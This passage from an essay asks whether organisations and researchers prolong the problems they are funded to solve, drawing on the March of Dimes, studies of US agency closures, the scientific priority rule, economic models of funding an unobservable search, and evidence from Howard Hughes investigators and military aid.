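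A sceptic can still object to the foundation's publicity. The historian David Oshinsky, whom Cochrane quotes in *Thought Provokers*, credits it with turning "a horrific but relatively uncommon disease into the most feared affliction of its time". Even at polio's height in the 1940s and 1950s, accidents killed ten times as many children as polio did, and cancer killed three times as many. The foundation therefore helped make the problem seem larger, and it profited from the fear. But exaggerating a problem is different from prolonging it, and the same publicity raised the money for the vaccine.

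Whether the goal changed depends on how one describes it. Perrow pointed out that if the goal was research on disease, or keeping the organisation going, or keeping its executives in positions of prestige, then only the means changed in 1958. The description also affects when the work counts as finished. Birth defects and premature births have many causes, so no single vaccine can end them. In 2003 the March of Dimes began a campaign to cut the rate of premature births by at least 15 per cent by 2010. The rate kept rising, and the foundation extended the campaign to 2020. Someone who knew only this later history might suspect the March of Dimes of living off an unsolved problem, although it had earlier helped to solve the problem of polio.

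### When the goal moves out of reach

Few organisations get the chance to close because they have succeeded. More commonly, circumstances change until the goal is irrelevant or unattainable, much as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, turned to public advocacy after concluding that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time. Sills compared four older American cases, which Banton and Sills summarise:

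| Organisation | First goal | What changed | Later activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) | Young men's spiritual, mental and social welfare | Society became more secular | More sport and social life, less evangelism | Admitted women, boys and non-Protestants |
| American Red Cross | Relief in wars and disasters | The world wars ended and government gave more disaster relief | Public health and blood donation | Grew in size and influence |
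| Woman's Christian Temperance Union | Abstinence from alcohol | Drinking became more acceptable in the middle class | Moral protest | Same size, but lower-status members |
| Townsend Organization | National pensions for the old | The Depression ended and private pensions spread | Recreation and retail sales | Membership fell sharply |

The Townsend Organization comes closest to the popular picture of a body that will do anything to stay alive, but it was the least successful at staying alive. The Temperance Union did nearly the opposite, and Perrow thought it was dying because its members cared more about ideological purity than about growth or even survival. Sills warned that these four cases were too fragmentary to show when an organisation will adapt and when it won't.

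### Counting the agencies that closed

Government agencies leave better records, and political scientists have used them to test the common belief that an agency, once created, lasts forever. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of the US agencies that existed in 1923, or about 15 per cent, had disappeared by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had closed by 1997. That is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis gives it as 62 per cent.

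Much of the gap comes from the way Kaufman drew his sample. He missed short-lived agencies that opened and closed between his two lists, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be better protected than independent ones. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that the risk of closure is highest about five years after an agency begins work. Many of Kaufman's agencies had also come through that period before 1923, whereas Lewis followed his from the start.

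The number of closures also depends on the definition of closure. Lewis counts an agency as closed if the government abolishes it together with all its functions, but also if its name, location and functions all change. In the second case, many of the same people may carry on with some of the same work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. The National Biological Service also closed, but most of its staff and duties moved to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines, by contrast, lost its personnel and most of its functions. Measuring how often governments give up an activity, and not just an office, would require a different count, which is why Greasley and Hanretty (2016) distinguish between ending an agency and ending a policy.

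Even so, agencies do die. Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organisations die, expecting private firms to have the highest rates, but found the highest average in the US federal government.

These closures are poor evidence that the agencies had solved their problems, because politics accounts for so many of them. Lewis estimates that an agency's risk of closure rises by about 67 per cent when the president belongs to a different party from the president in office when it was created. Agencies created by statute face about half the risk of those created by executive action. Lewis's results also imply that agencies their founders meant to be temporary face nearly four times the usual risk, an encouraging sign for sunset laws, under which an agency expires unless legislators renew it. In Britain, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found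 that those that performed poorly against their targets were no more likely to close. Ministers tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created, and the replacements performed no better.

Lewis's count is also limited as a guide to institutions that work on unsolved technical problems, because it leaves out research and educational bodies such as the National Institute of Mental Health and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Neither Lewis's figures nor Kaufman's can show whether research institutes close more or less often than other agencies.

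### Who gains from a failing organisation

In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker examined organisations that last a long time despite performing poorly. They treated performance and persistence as separate questions, whereas economists usually expect efficient organisations to replace inefficient ones. According to Schweitzer Online's summary of their theory, managers have a critical influence on how well an organisation performs, but its persistence depends on the often competing interests of owners, managers, workers and the public.

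Suppose, for example, that a factory loses its owners $1 million a year. Its 300 workers would each earn $10,000 a year less elsewhere, so closing it would cost them $3 million a year in total. Its suppliers and the town would lose money too. The owners want to close it, but the workers, suppliers and town have good reason to try to keep it open through wage cuts, tax relief or political pressure. If these change the owners' minds, the factory stays open and may go on performing badly, even though the workers gain nothing from the bad performance itself.

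A research institute may be even easier to keep going, because its funder often has no profit or loss to judge it by. Perrow observed that a legislature may be content for a welfare agency simply to exist, as evidence of some effort, provided nobody complains much. A ministry could treat an institute for a famous disease in the same way. The staff would keep their salaries, the city would keep the jobs, and the minister would have something to point to when patients asked what the government was doing. They would all have reason to resist an audit that found the institute was making no progress, and the institute would keep money that might have done more good elsewhere. But none of them would need to suppress a cure. If another laboratory found one, they would most likely do what the March of Dimes did and look for another disease.

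## Credit for being first pulls against delay

The staff of a failing institute might be tempted to hide a cure if they found one themselves. The prospect of credit might deter them, because in most sciences it goes to whoever announces a discovery first. They would risk losing it if they waited while other people were looking for the same cure.

### The right to a discovery

In 1957 Robert Merton, who had earlier described goal displacement among officials, asked why many great scientists, including some who were otherwise modest, had fought bitterly over who discovered something first. Isaac Newton worked out the calculus in the 1660s but published almost nothing about it, and Gottfried Leibniz published his own version in 1684. When the two sides fell out over the credit, the Royal Society appointed a committee to decide. Newton, the Society's president, secretly wrote much of the committee's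 report.

Merton concluded that people in these disputes were defending a norm. Vanity was too simple an explanation, he thought, because bystanders with nothing to gain joined in and talked about theft. Scientists treat a discovery as the discoverer's property, but anyone may use it once it is public, so the discoverer keeps only recognition. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) lists Merton's examples of such recognition, which include the Nobel Prize, election to the Royal Society and laws that bear the discoverer's name.

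The *priority rule* is the custom of giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whom Rubin and Schneider quote, divides it into two parts: scientists earn rewards only for what they achieve, regardless of effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement. Under a strict version of the rule, a group that spent twenty years on a problem and came second by a week would get nothing.

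### Credit as capital

In a 1975 article, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described each science as a field in which researchers compete for authority, by which he meant both technical competence and power over other researchers. The people best able to judge a result are usually the author's competitors, so recognition is hard to win. Newcomers can build on accepted ideas, which is fairly safe, or take the greater risk of trying to overturn them. Established researchers tend to defend the existing order because their authority rests on it. This resistance is closer to lock-in than to problem preservation, because a professor who has spent thirty years on one method has good reason to resist a rival method but would be delighted to see the old one solve the problem.

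Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar went further in *Laboratory Life* (1979). Latour had spent about two years observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute, which Jonas Salk founded with the polio foundation's support. Scientists there talked about credit constantly, but mostly seemed to want it because it helped them get the means for more work. A grant pays for the instruments and staff needed to produce data. The scientists turn the data into arguments and then papers, and if other scientists believe the papers, the laboratory can get its next grant more easily. Latour and Woolgar called this the cycle of credit, and thought that scientists mainly try to keep it moving quickly.

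The laboratory's history shows how solving a problem can keep the cycle of credit going. Its head, Roger Guillemin, had raced a former colleague, Andrew Schally, to find the structure of TRF, a brain hormone that acts on the pituitary gland. Both groups had it by 1969, and both men shared in the 1977 Nobel Prize in medicine. Both groups still had work to do, because they could apply the same skills to other brain hormones. A laboratory like this gets no credit to reinvest from a solution it hasn't published. An organisation whose skills fit only one problem would find it harder to use the credit for new work.

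### Spreading people over rival approaches

The priority rule also affects which approach people try. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists looking for the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the photographs give a single chemist the better chance, so every chemist who cares only about finding the truth chooses the photographs. But only model building would have worked, so the chemists have not found the structure.

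In a neighbouring country the chemists care only about winning a prize. Let *N* be the number of chemists, *n* the number using X-rays, and p₁(n) the chance that X-rays succeed with *n* people on them. The chance that model-building succeeds with the others is p₂(N − n). If a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win. A chemist using X-rays therefore does better by switching whenever

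p₂(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > p₁(n) / n

The left side is the chemist's chance of winning the prize after joining the model-builders, and the right side is the chance if the chemist stays.

Suppose 30 chemists are looking for a structure. With enough people, X-rays have a 60 per cent chance of success and model-building 30 per cent, and the first few people on each method add most of its chance. (In Kitcher's notation, pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), here with k = 0.5.) If all 30 use X-rays, each has a 2 per cent chance of the prize. The first to switch to model-building has about 12 per cent, so people keep switching until 20 are using X-rays and 10 are building models. Each then has a chance of about 3 per cent, and nobody gains by moving. In general, the number using X-rays settles near p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), where N is the total number of chemists. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never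 both work, so the chance that someone finds the structure rises from 60 per cent to almost 90. The best possible split, with 16 using X-rays and 14 building models, would be barely better.

Greed can therefore do some good, and so can stubbornness. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few people, notably Alexander du Toit, stuck with continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists seemed to have shown it was impossible.

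The result depends on how quickly a new approach pays off. Suppose instead that model-building needs a team of ten to reach its full 30 per cent, and that the first few people achieve little. In Kitcher's S-shaped version of the model, someone who left the X-ray group alone would have less than a 1 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 2 per cent for staying. Everyone therefore stays, and the field keeps the old method even though nobody is defending it. Five people who left together would each have about a 3 per cent chance. Kitcher concludes that some autocracy can help, because a laboratory director who changes approach takes the graduate students along.

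Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the priority rule is especially efficient where a second success adds little to the first. Society benefits greatly from the first discovery of a molecule's structure but very little from a second, so it makes sense to reward only the first discoverer. Strevens also considers a scheme called Marge, which rewards each scientist for how much they add to their project's chance of success.

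These models assume that scientists know what everyone else in their area is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) questioned this in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* and tested it by simulation. They scattered 500 scientists over a 35-by-35-unit surface with opposite edges joined, and rewarded them under the Marge scheme. Each scientist chose between two projects with equal prospects and rewards, one of which needed more people, and could see only colleagues within a certain distance. When that distance fell to 12 units, most worked on the easier project. Below 7 units, none worked on the harder one. Scientists who can see only a few others on the easier project will overestimate how much one more person would add to it. The distances have no direct counterpart in a real field, but the simulation shows how a hard problem could be left almost untouched even if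 the reward for solving it were just as large.

### A laboratory with a solution in the drawer

A hypothetical case shows how strongly the wish for credit works against keeping a problem open. A laboratory has secretly solved a famous problem and receives 1 million a year as long as the problem stays open. Publishing would end that income but bring a one-time gain worth 5 million in prizes, reputation and new grants. The laboratory discounts future gains at 5 per cent a year, so it values them less the later they arrive.

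If nobody else is working on the problem, the laboratory can wait forever. The present value of all its future income, called its continuation value, is 1/0.05 = 20 million. That is four times what it would get by publishing, so it does not publish.

Suppose rivals would find the solution at a rate of 0.3 a year, an average wait of a little over three years. Once a rival publishes, the income stops and the laboratory gets no credit. This risk works like an extra discount rate, so waiting is now worth only 1/(0.05 + 0.3), or about 2.9 million, and the laboratory does better to publish. At a rate of 0.15 it would be indifferent, since 1/(0.05 + 0.15) is 5 million. So even a completely cynical laboratory publishes if it expects somebody else to find the solution within six years or so.

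This holds even if there are six rivals who would all prefer the problem to stay open, because each fears that another will publish. An employee who could take the secret elsewhere is also a rival.

### When waiting still pays

The conclusion is sensitive to the numbers, though. Each row below changes one assumption in the case with rivals:

| Change | Waiting is worth | Publishing is worth |
|---|---|---|
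| None | 2.9 million | 5 million |
| One rival instead of six equal ones | 10 million | 5 million |
| The runner-up still gets 79 per cent of the gain | 6.2 million | 5 million |
| Experts' doubts halve the gain from publishing | 2.9 million | 2.5 million |
| The open problem brings in 3 million a year | 8.6 million | 5 million |

A laboratory may have few rivals because it owns the only suitable instrument. Difficulty also weakens competition, because rivals take longer to solve a harder problem. Competition therefore does least to stop laboratories from hiding solutions to the problems that stay open longest, although fewer laboratories will have such solutions to hide.

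The figure of 79 per cent comes from a study of real races to publish protein structures. Laboratories deposit the structures they have worked out in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, so its records can be used to identify who was working on the same structure at the same time. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that Hill and Stein analysed more than 1,600 such races between 1999 and 2017. Papers that came second were almost 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years, but they were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published at all. The priority rule is much milder here than in Merton's or Strevens's account. If the runner-up in the made-up case kept 79 per cent of the 5 million, the laboratory would not publish until rivals arrived at a rate of about 0.7 a year, rather than 0.15.

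Citations measure money or fame only roughly, and a second protein structure is useful as a check on the first. The second person to prove a famous theorem probably gets much less credit. Even so, the figures suggest that fear of being second puts less pressure on an ordinary laboratory than the simple calculation implies.

A discoverer can also try to secure the credit while keeping the result secret. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, which he solved for readers two years later. If somebody else had announced the law in the meantime, Hooke could have shown that he already had it. Scientific American lists secrecy among the drawbacks of winner-take-all credit.

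The gain from publishing also depends on whether experts can recognise a correct solution. Kitcher assumes that any answer to the molecule problem is recognisably right or wrong. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the priority rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If experts can't tell a real solution from a mistaken one, as is the case in alignment, publishing may lead to a dispute instead of a prize. A rival's announcement also wouldn't necessarily end the funding, and if the funding continued, waiting could be worth close to the original 20 million.

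The example so far treats the laboratory as one person, but real laboratories have many. Suppose a junior researcher finds the solution but most of the credit would go to the head of the laboratory. The researcher earns 100,000 a year from the project and could expect to gain only 200,000 from publishing. With rivals at the same rate of 0.3, waiting is worth about 286,000, so the researcher has a small reason to keep quiet, at least until a better job turns up. Even with most of the credit, a head who is already famous gains less from one more discovery and has a whole budget to protect.

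Credit does tend to go to people who are already well placed. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no hidden mechanism could underlie quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found it again in 1964 and got the credit, as Rubin and Schneider recount. They suggest that people credit whoever they first hear about. They simulated this in networks of 100 scientists, in which two scientists made the same discovery at the same time and the news spread from colleague to colleague. The older members, who had more connections, won more often. When the network had two equally able social groups, one of which had entered science earlier, members of the established group won about 42 per cent of contests against the newcomers, lost about 17 per cent and tied the rest. For a scientist with few connections, then, being first brings less credit than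 it should under the priority rule, and disputes such as the recent one over credit for work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow are partly about whose name people will remember.

### When nobody has the solution

All of these calculations apply to a laboratory that already has the answer. Nobody has the answer to most long-standing problems, so the laboratory is choosing whether to look for one, and competition can't force it to reveal a solution it never tried to find.

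Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans examined how this choice is rewarded in biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; journal version 2015). They treated existing knowledge as a network of chemicals and the relationships between them. Scientists could take the riskier course of introducing a new chemical or relationship, or they could study known ones in more depth. Risky work was more likely to be ignored, but also more likely to have a high impact and win recognition. Its average reward was higher than that of conservative work, but not by enough to make up for the extra risk. The mix of strategies hardly changed even as chemical knowledge grew enormously.

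Finding a new link between two chemicals is very different from solving a famous problem, so these results are only indirect evidence about why such problems stay open. Still, they fit selection for tractable work better than problem preservation.

Suppose a safe project always brings 10 citations, while a risky one has a one in five chance of bringing 60 and otherwise brings none. The risky project is better on average, with 12 citations. But a researcher who needs at least 5 to renew a grant is certain to keep it with the safe project and has an 80 per cent chance of losing it with the risky one. Each researcher therefore has a good reason to choose the safe project, even though a funder supporting fifty of them would want them all to take the risk, since about ten would succeed and bring in more citations than fifty safe projects.

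## What economists learned about paying for a search

A funder who persuades researchers to take on a risky problem may still not know whether they are working on it. Years of failure may mean that the problem is hard, that it has no solution, or that the researchers spent the grant on something else. In the 1990s the economists Dirk Bergemann and Ulrich Hege built a model of this situation, and most later work on the subject starts from it. They were thinking of venture capital for start-ups, but they pointed out that governments, universities and foundations face the same difficulty whenever a grant comes up for renewal.

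### A search the funder cannot watch

Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning* (journal version 1998), imagine an entrepreneur, who could equally be a researcher, with an idea and no money. The project is either feasible or impossible, and at the start neither the entrepreneur nor the investor knows which. If it is feasible, each year of honest work has a fixed chance of success.

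The researcher controls the money and can divert it, whether by stealing it, taking things easy, or spending it on a different project that will produce papers sooner. The funder sees only whether the search has succeeded, so the contract rewards success and pays nothing for failure. A payment for failure would go to honest and dishonest researchers alike, and would make success less attractive.

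Every failure makes the funder more doubtful. Let α be the probability that the project is feasible, and λ the chance that a year of honest work succeeds if it is. After a failed year, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

α(1 − λ) / (1 − αλ)

The numerator is the chance that the project is feasible and the year's work failed anyway. The denominator is the chance that the year's work failed, whether or not the project is feasible. A researcher who secretly diverted the money has learned nothing from the failure and still puts the chance of feasibility at α, while the funder, who assumes that the work took place, now puts it lower.

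### An example with two years

Suppose the project is feasible with probability 0.5, and honest work on a feasible project succeeds with probability 0.4 a year. Funding is 1 unit a year, and the interest rate is zero.

If the funder offers only one year, honest work succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, while diverting the money brings in 1 for certain. The researcher will work only if 0.2 times the reward is at least 1, so the reward must be at least 5.

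If the funder also offers a second year, that year is easiest to work out first. After an honest first year that failed, the probability that the project is feasible has dropped to (0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375. Honest work in the second year then succeeds with probability 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15, so the reward must be at least 1/0.15, or 6.67. At that minimum, the researcher expects to get 1 from the second year, whether by working or by diverting.

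In the first year, a researcher who works has a 0.2 chance of the first-year reward, *w*, and a 0.8 chance of going on to a second year worth 1. Working is therefore worth 0.2*w* + 0.8.

A researcher who diverts gets 1 immediately and is certain to reach the second year. This researcher also still thinks the project has an even chance of being feasible, and so expects honest work in the second year to succeed with probability 0.2 instead of 0.15. The second year is therefore worth 0.2 × 6.67 = 1.33, and diverting is worth 2.33 in total.

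To make working at least as good, 0.2*w* + 0.8 must be at least 2.33, so *w* must be at least 7.67. The total has three parts:

| Part of the first-year reward | Amount | What it makes up for |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation to divert this year's money | 5.00 | The 1 that the researcher could take now |
| Loss of next year's funding | 1.00 | Success ends the project, and the second year was worth 1 |
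| Private optimism | 1.67 | A researcher who diverts is more hopeful than the funder about the second year |
| Total | 7.67 | |

The 1.00 in the middle is the researcher's continuation value, which makes up about an eighth of the reward in this example. It corresponds to problem preservation, although the researcher is only putting off the search for a solution, not hiding one.

### Why funders give up too soon

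The higher reward can make the funder stop paying sooner. Suppose a solution is worth 15 to the funder. Offering one year of funding brings an average profit of 0.2 × (15 − 5) − 1 = 1, while offering two brings only about 0.67 because the first-year reward is higher. The funder therefore prefers to offer one year, even though a second would produce an average of 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 for a cost of 1. A second year is worth its cost if a solution is worth at least 6.67, but this funder gains from offering it only if a solution is worth more than about 17.8.

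The funder also has trouble sticking to one year. Once the first year has failed, the higher first-year reward no longer matters, and a second year would bring the funder an average profit of 0.25. A researcher who expects this will not believe the deadline, and will divert the first year's money unless the reward is 7.67 after all. The funder would do better with a deadline it could not extend.

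This is nearly the reverse of the popular suspicion. The researcher does have a reason to drag out the work, but a funder who understands that reason stops paying too early, and problems go unsolved because nobody is working on them. This model would not easily explain fifty years of generous funding unless the solution were extremely valuable or the funder were careless. Bergemann and Hege do cite Qian and Xu (1998), who thought bureaucratic research systems tended to keep paying for projects they should have dropped.

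Bergemann and Hege consider several ways for a funder to reduce the reward, including checking how the researcher spends the money. Checks work best towards the end, because a researcher who knows they will have to spend the money honestly in the second year has less to gain by waiting for it. In the example, a second-year check saves the funder 1.33 on average and is needed only 80 per cent of the time. A first-year check saves 1.53 but is always needed, so it saves less per unit spent on checking.

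Another is to put somebody new in charge for the second year. The first researcher then has no second year to look forward to and will work for a reward of 5. In practice, a newcomer might need most of the year to catch up, a delay the model leaves out. The funder can also divide the project into stages and pay for each only when the previous one has produced a result. This works if outsiders can recognise an intermediate result, which is easier for a drug trial than for a conjecture.

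### When the funder knows and pays anyway

In a second paper, *The Financing of Innovation* (2001, journal version 2005), Bergemann and Hege asked what happens if the funder can see the diversion but cannot prove it in court. In their model, the two sides make a new agreement every year, with no binding promises about the future. The table continues the earlier example for a solution worth 20.

| Year | Probability that the project is feasible | Chance of success that year | Expected value of the year's work |
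|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

A year's work costs 1, so the search is worth continuing for four years. But each year's expected value has to cover the funder's 1 and pay at least 1 to the researcher, who could otherwise keep the budget. It falls below 2 in the fourth year, so funding ends after three, whether or not the funder can see what the researcher is doing.

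The difference is how fast the money arrives before then. If the funder sees that the researcher diverted this year's money, both know that the project is as promising as it was before. It is therefore still worth funding, and a funder who cannot commit to refusing will pay again. The researcher could repeat this for ever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, an endless income of 1 a year is worth 20, and the researcher would lose that income by succeeding.

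The effect is large even if everyone knows that the project is feasible. Such a project costs 2.5 on average to complete, so society gains from it if a solution is worth more than that. In the model, the funder pays at full speed only if a solution is worth at least 25. If it is worth 15, the funder pays half as fast as the researcher could use the money. The funder slows down because the researcher is less tempted to prolong a slower flow of money.

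If the funder cannot see the diversion, it treats each failure as bad news about the project and eventually stops paying, so the researcher cannot go on forever. Bergemann and Hege were surprised to find that projects get more funding when the diversion is hidden, even though the researcher must also be paid for being privately more optimistic than the funder. They add that this advantage would shrink, and at some point disappear, if the project already had a short, fixed time limit.

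This gives some reason to worry about funders who are close to the people they fund. A programme manager who knows that a laboratory wasted the year, but thinks its problem is as important as ever, may renew the grant for those reasons. Distance also helps only if the funder really becomes more doubtful, and a ministry that is content for an institute to exist may never do so, however many years go by.

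Bergemann and Hege suggest that funding rival projects with the same aim could also limit stalling. A researcher who waits may then lose to a rival, much as under the priority rule, and the reduced delay may be worth the cost of duplicated work.

### Deadlines and contracts

Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, studied a similar relationship in which the funder again cannot commit to what it will do later. The better a researcher's prospects after a failure, the more it costs to get the researcher to work now, so the funder has a motive to make those prospects worse. It may do so by delaying the next round of money, as they explain in a 2009 working-paper version. The most efficient arrangements put as much work as possible into an initial period, when it is most valuable, and then switch to the worst terms the two sides could plausibly keep to. This resembles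 a deadline, though the researcher may get a trickle of money afterwards.

A real agency would find this hard to carry out. Delay wastes time on a problem the agency wants solved, and research staff waiting for a late grant may leave for other jobs. A programme whose founders fixed its closing date in advance would have less need for such threats.

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, gave the funder full power to commit. They found that no problem remains if the funder knows how able the researcher is and the researcher can pay up front. In the example with a solution worth 20, four years of searching are worth about 5.6 on average after costs. A researcher with savings could buy the project for 5.6, pay for the work, and collect the full 20 on success. Nobody would need to monitor the researcher, because any money wasted would be the researcher's own.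 Few academics could afford such a purchase, and the difficulties in Bergemann and Hege's model come partly from the researcher's having no money.

Problems arise when the researcher's ability is also hidden. The funder would like to offer different contracts to more able and less able researchers, but a more able researcher could pretend to be less able and collect easy rewards. To make this pretence less profitable, the funder ends the less able researcher's contract too early, while giving the more able researcher the right amount of time. Halac and colleagues find that raising everybody's ability can lower the overall chance of success, because the funder may respond by cutting the less able researchers' time further.

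Better researchers should not always be given more time. Suppose a project has a 0.5 probability of being feasible and that, if it is, an ordinary researcher would succeed with probability 0.4 a year and a brilliant one with probability 0.8. If the brilliant researcher fails for a year, the probability that the project is feasible drops to 0.17, and the chance of success in a second year is 0.13. If the ordinary researcher fails for a year, the chance of success in a second year is 0.15. A problem that a field's best people have failed to solve in a year may therefore be a worse bet than one that its average members have failed to solve, even if the best people are willing to carry on.

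In Halac and colleagues' model, an idle researcher also gains something different: he saves effort, whereas in Bergemann and Hege's he pockets a budget that success would take away. This removes the 1.00 from the table of rewards, so without interest the researcher will work for a bonus of 6.67 in each year. With interest, the first bonus can be slightly smaller, so bonuses rise until the contract ends on its fixed date.

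The comparison suggests that continuation values matter when researchers' funding depends on a problem remaining unsolved. A tenured professor loses no income by solving a problem, but may prefer an easier life. A laboratory funded by grants for one problem has the same temptation, and could also lose its budget by solving it. A funder worried about this second incentive could promise successful researchers money for whatever they want to do next.

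### The case for tolerating early failure

All of these economists want life after a failure to be fairly unattractive. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) argued almost the opposite, that the best way to motivate innovation is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to pay well for long-term success. He also thought it essential that people have job security, prompt feedback on their work, and a pay plan that their employer will not change later.

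The disagreement comes from the researcher's alternatives to searching. In Bergemann and Hege's model, the researcher can search or divert the money. In Manso's, the researcher can also keep using a familiar method that works reasonably well, and a funder who punishes failure will encourage that choice.

Suppose a familiar method succeeds half the time each year. A new method has a 30 per cent chance of being sound, in which case it succeeds every year, and otherwise it never does. A researcher who tries it for a year can go back to the familiar method if it fails. If the funder pays 1 for each success over two years, the familiar method earns an average of 1. Trying the new one earns 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the researcher stays with the familiar method. Firing people who fail in the first year widens the gap, since the familiar method then earns 0.75 and the new one 0.6.

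Now suppose the funder ignores the first year and pays 2 for a success in the second. The familiar method still earns 1, but the new one earns 1.3. A researcher who did nothing in the first year could use only the familiar method in the second and would earn 1, so the late payment discourages idleness too.

Which advice a funder should follow depends on what it fears. A funder that thinks its researchers are idle should shorten the contract and reward only success. If it thinks they are hard-working but timid, as in selection for tractable work, it should lengthen the contract and forgive failures. The wrong remedy can do harm. A strict two-year deadline would push a timid field further towards safe papers, while a ten-year grant with no checks on progress would keep funding a researcher who had quietly stopped trying.

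### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence for Manso's side comes from American biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a private charity that pays selected scientists to follow their own ideas at their home universities. It tolerates early failure and judges them on long-term success. Scientists with ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles, must say in advance what they will deliver, and may lose their funding if they fail to.

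In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. HHMI picks people who are already very successful, so a simple comparison would have proved little. The economists gave more weight to the NIH-funded scientists whose earlier records most resembled those of the investigators. They then compared how each group's output changed after the date of the appointments, so any constant difference in talent would cancel out.

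The HHMI investigators published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations. They also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect more hits and more flops if the investigators were taking more risks, and their research topics also changed in ways that suggest they were exploring new areas.

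There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect, which may be too good to be true, according to the blog Nintil. The weighting can adjust for a scientist's past record, but not for signs of promise that HHMI's judges noticed and a publication list would not show. The title of HHMI investigator may also attract citations. Bob Grant's *The HHMI Bump* describes a later study, also involving Azoulay, of more than 3,600 papers by 424 investigators. Papers that came out just before their authors' appointments received 12 per cent more citations than expected, although the appointment could not have improved work already in print. That increase is much smaller than 96 per cent, but it could lift some papers into the top 1 per cent.

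The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tolerating failure, because HHMI investigators get freedom to change direction and a more secure income as well. NIH has a similar arrangement in its own laboratories, whose senior investigators do not have to apply for grants. In the 2022 fiscal year, it spent about $5 billion on these laboratories and $39 billion on outside research. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* finds that the in-house work stands out for its influence on later clinical studies. This fits NIH's medical mission, but it is a different kind of success from the highly cited papers in the HHMI study.

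It is also unclear how many people could be funded on such terms. Nintil notes that Azoulay has doubts about how well the HHMI model would scale. HHMI appoints a small elite who have already worked very hard for years, so it has little reason to fear that they will stop. A funder with thousands of grantees knows much less about each one.

The HHMI result is encouraging but indirect evidence about problems that have stayed open for decades. The investigators were free to drop a problem that was going badly, and the economists counted highly cited papers, not solved problems. The study supports the view that short, strict grants push good scientists towards safer work, but it doesn't show that looser grants would have solved any particular problem.

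### Military aid and terrorist groups

Few studies have tested statistically whether people prolong a problem because they are paid to deal with it. In one of them, *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, Bapat (2011) asked why the United States kept giving military aid to countries with terrorist groups on their territory when the aid had a poor record of success.

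In Bapat's model, the host government receives weapons and training that help it control its territory, but only while the terrorist campaign continues, so it has little incentive to end the campaign quickly. The aid corresponds to the research budget in Bergemann and Hege's model, and the host government to the researcher. Bapat tested the argument on data about terrorist campaigns and found that aid did not end them sooner.

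This is hard to interpret partly because the United States is likely to give the most aid where the groups are hardest to defeat. *Paying Them to Hate US* (2020) addresses a related question with a method designed to avoid this problem, using changes in military aid that were close to random from the recipient's point of view. It covers 173 countries from 1968 to 2014 and finds that more aid made a country more likely to produce anti-American terrorism. This is better evidence that aid can backfire, but weaker evidence of problem preservation, because aid could also increase terrorism by making people angry with the United States or with the government it was arming.

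Aid does not always have this effect. Political Violence at a Glance's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015) contrasts two countries that received American help after attacks on Western targets. Indonesia got more military cooperation and an elite counterterrorism force after the Bali bombing of 2002, and its democratic government virtually eliminated the threat of transnational terrorism there. Yemen got a surge of aid and a new paramilitary force after the bombing of the USS Cole in 2000, but by May 2015 al-Qaeda's local branch controlled nearly all of the country's southern half. Both governments had a financial reason to go slowly, yet the threat persisted only in Yemen, and two cases aren't enough to establish why.

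Bapat's study applies only partly to research. The United States cannot hire a rival government to police Yemen, whereas a research funder can usually find another laboratory. A government can also hold back against a group that it knows how to weaken, much as the rat-catchers of Hanoi could let their rats go. Researchers rarely know how to solve an unsolved problem, so they can usually prolong it only by searching less hard. The closest parallel would be a national institute that had the only suitable equipment, expected to lose its budget if it succeeded, and answered to a ministry that could not abandon the problem.

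## Fusion power and Alzheimer's disease as long-funded problems

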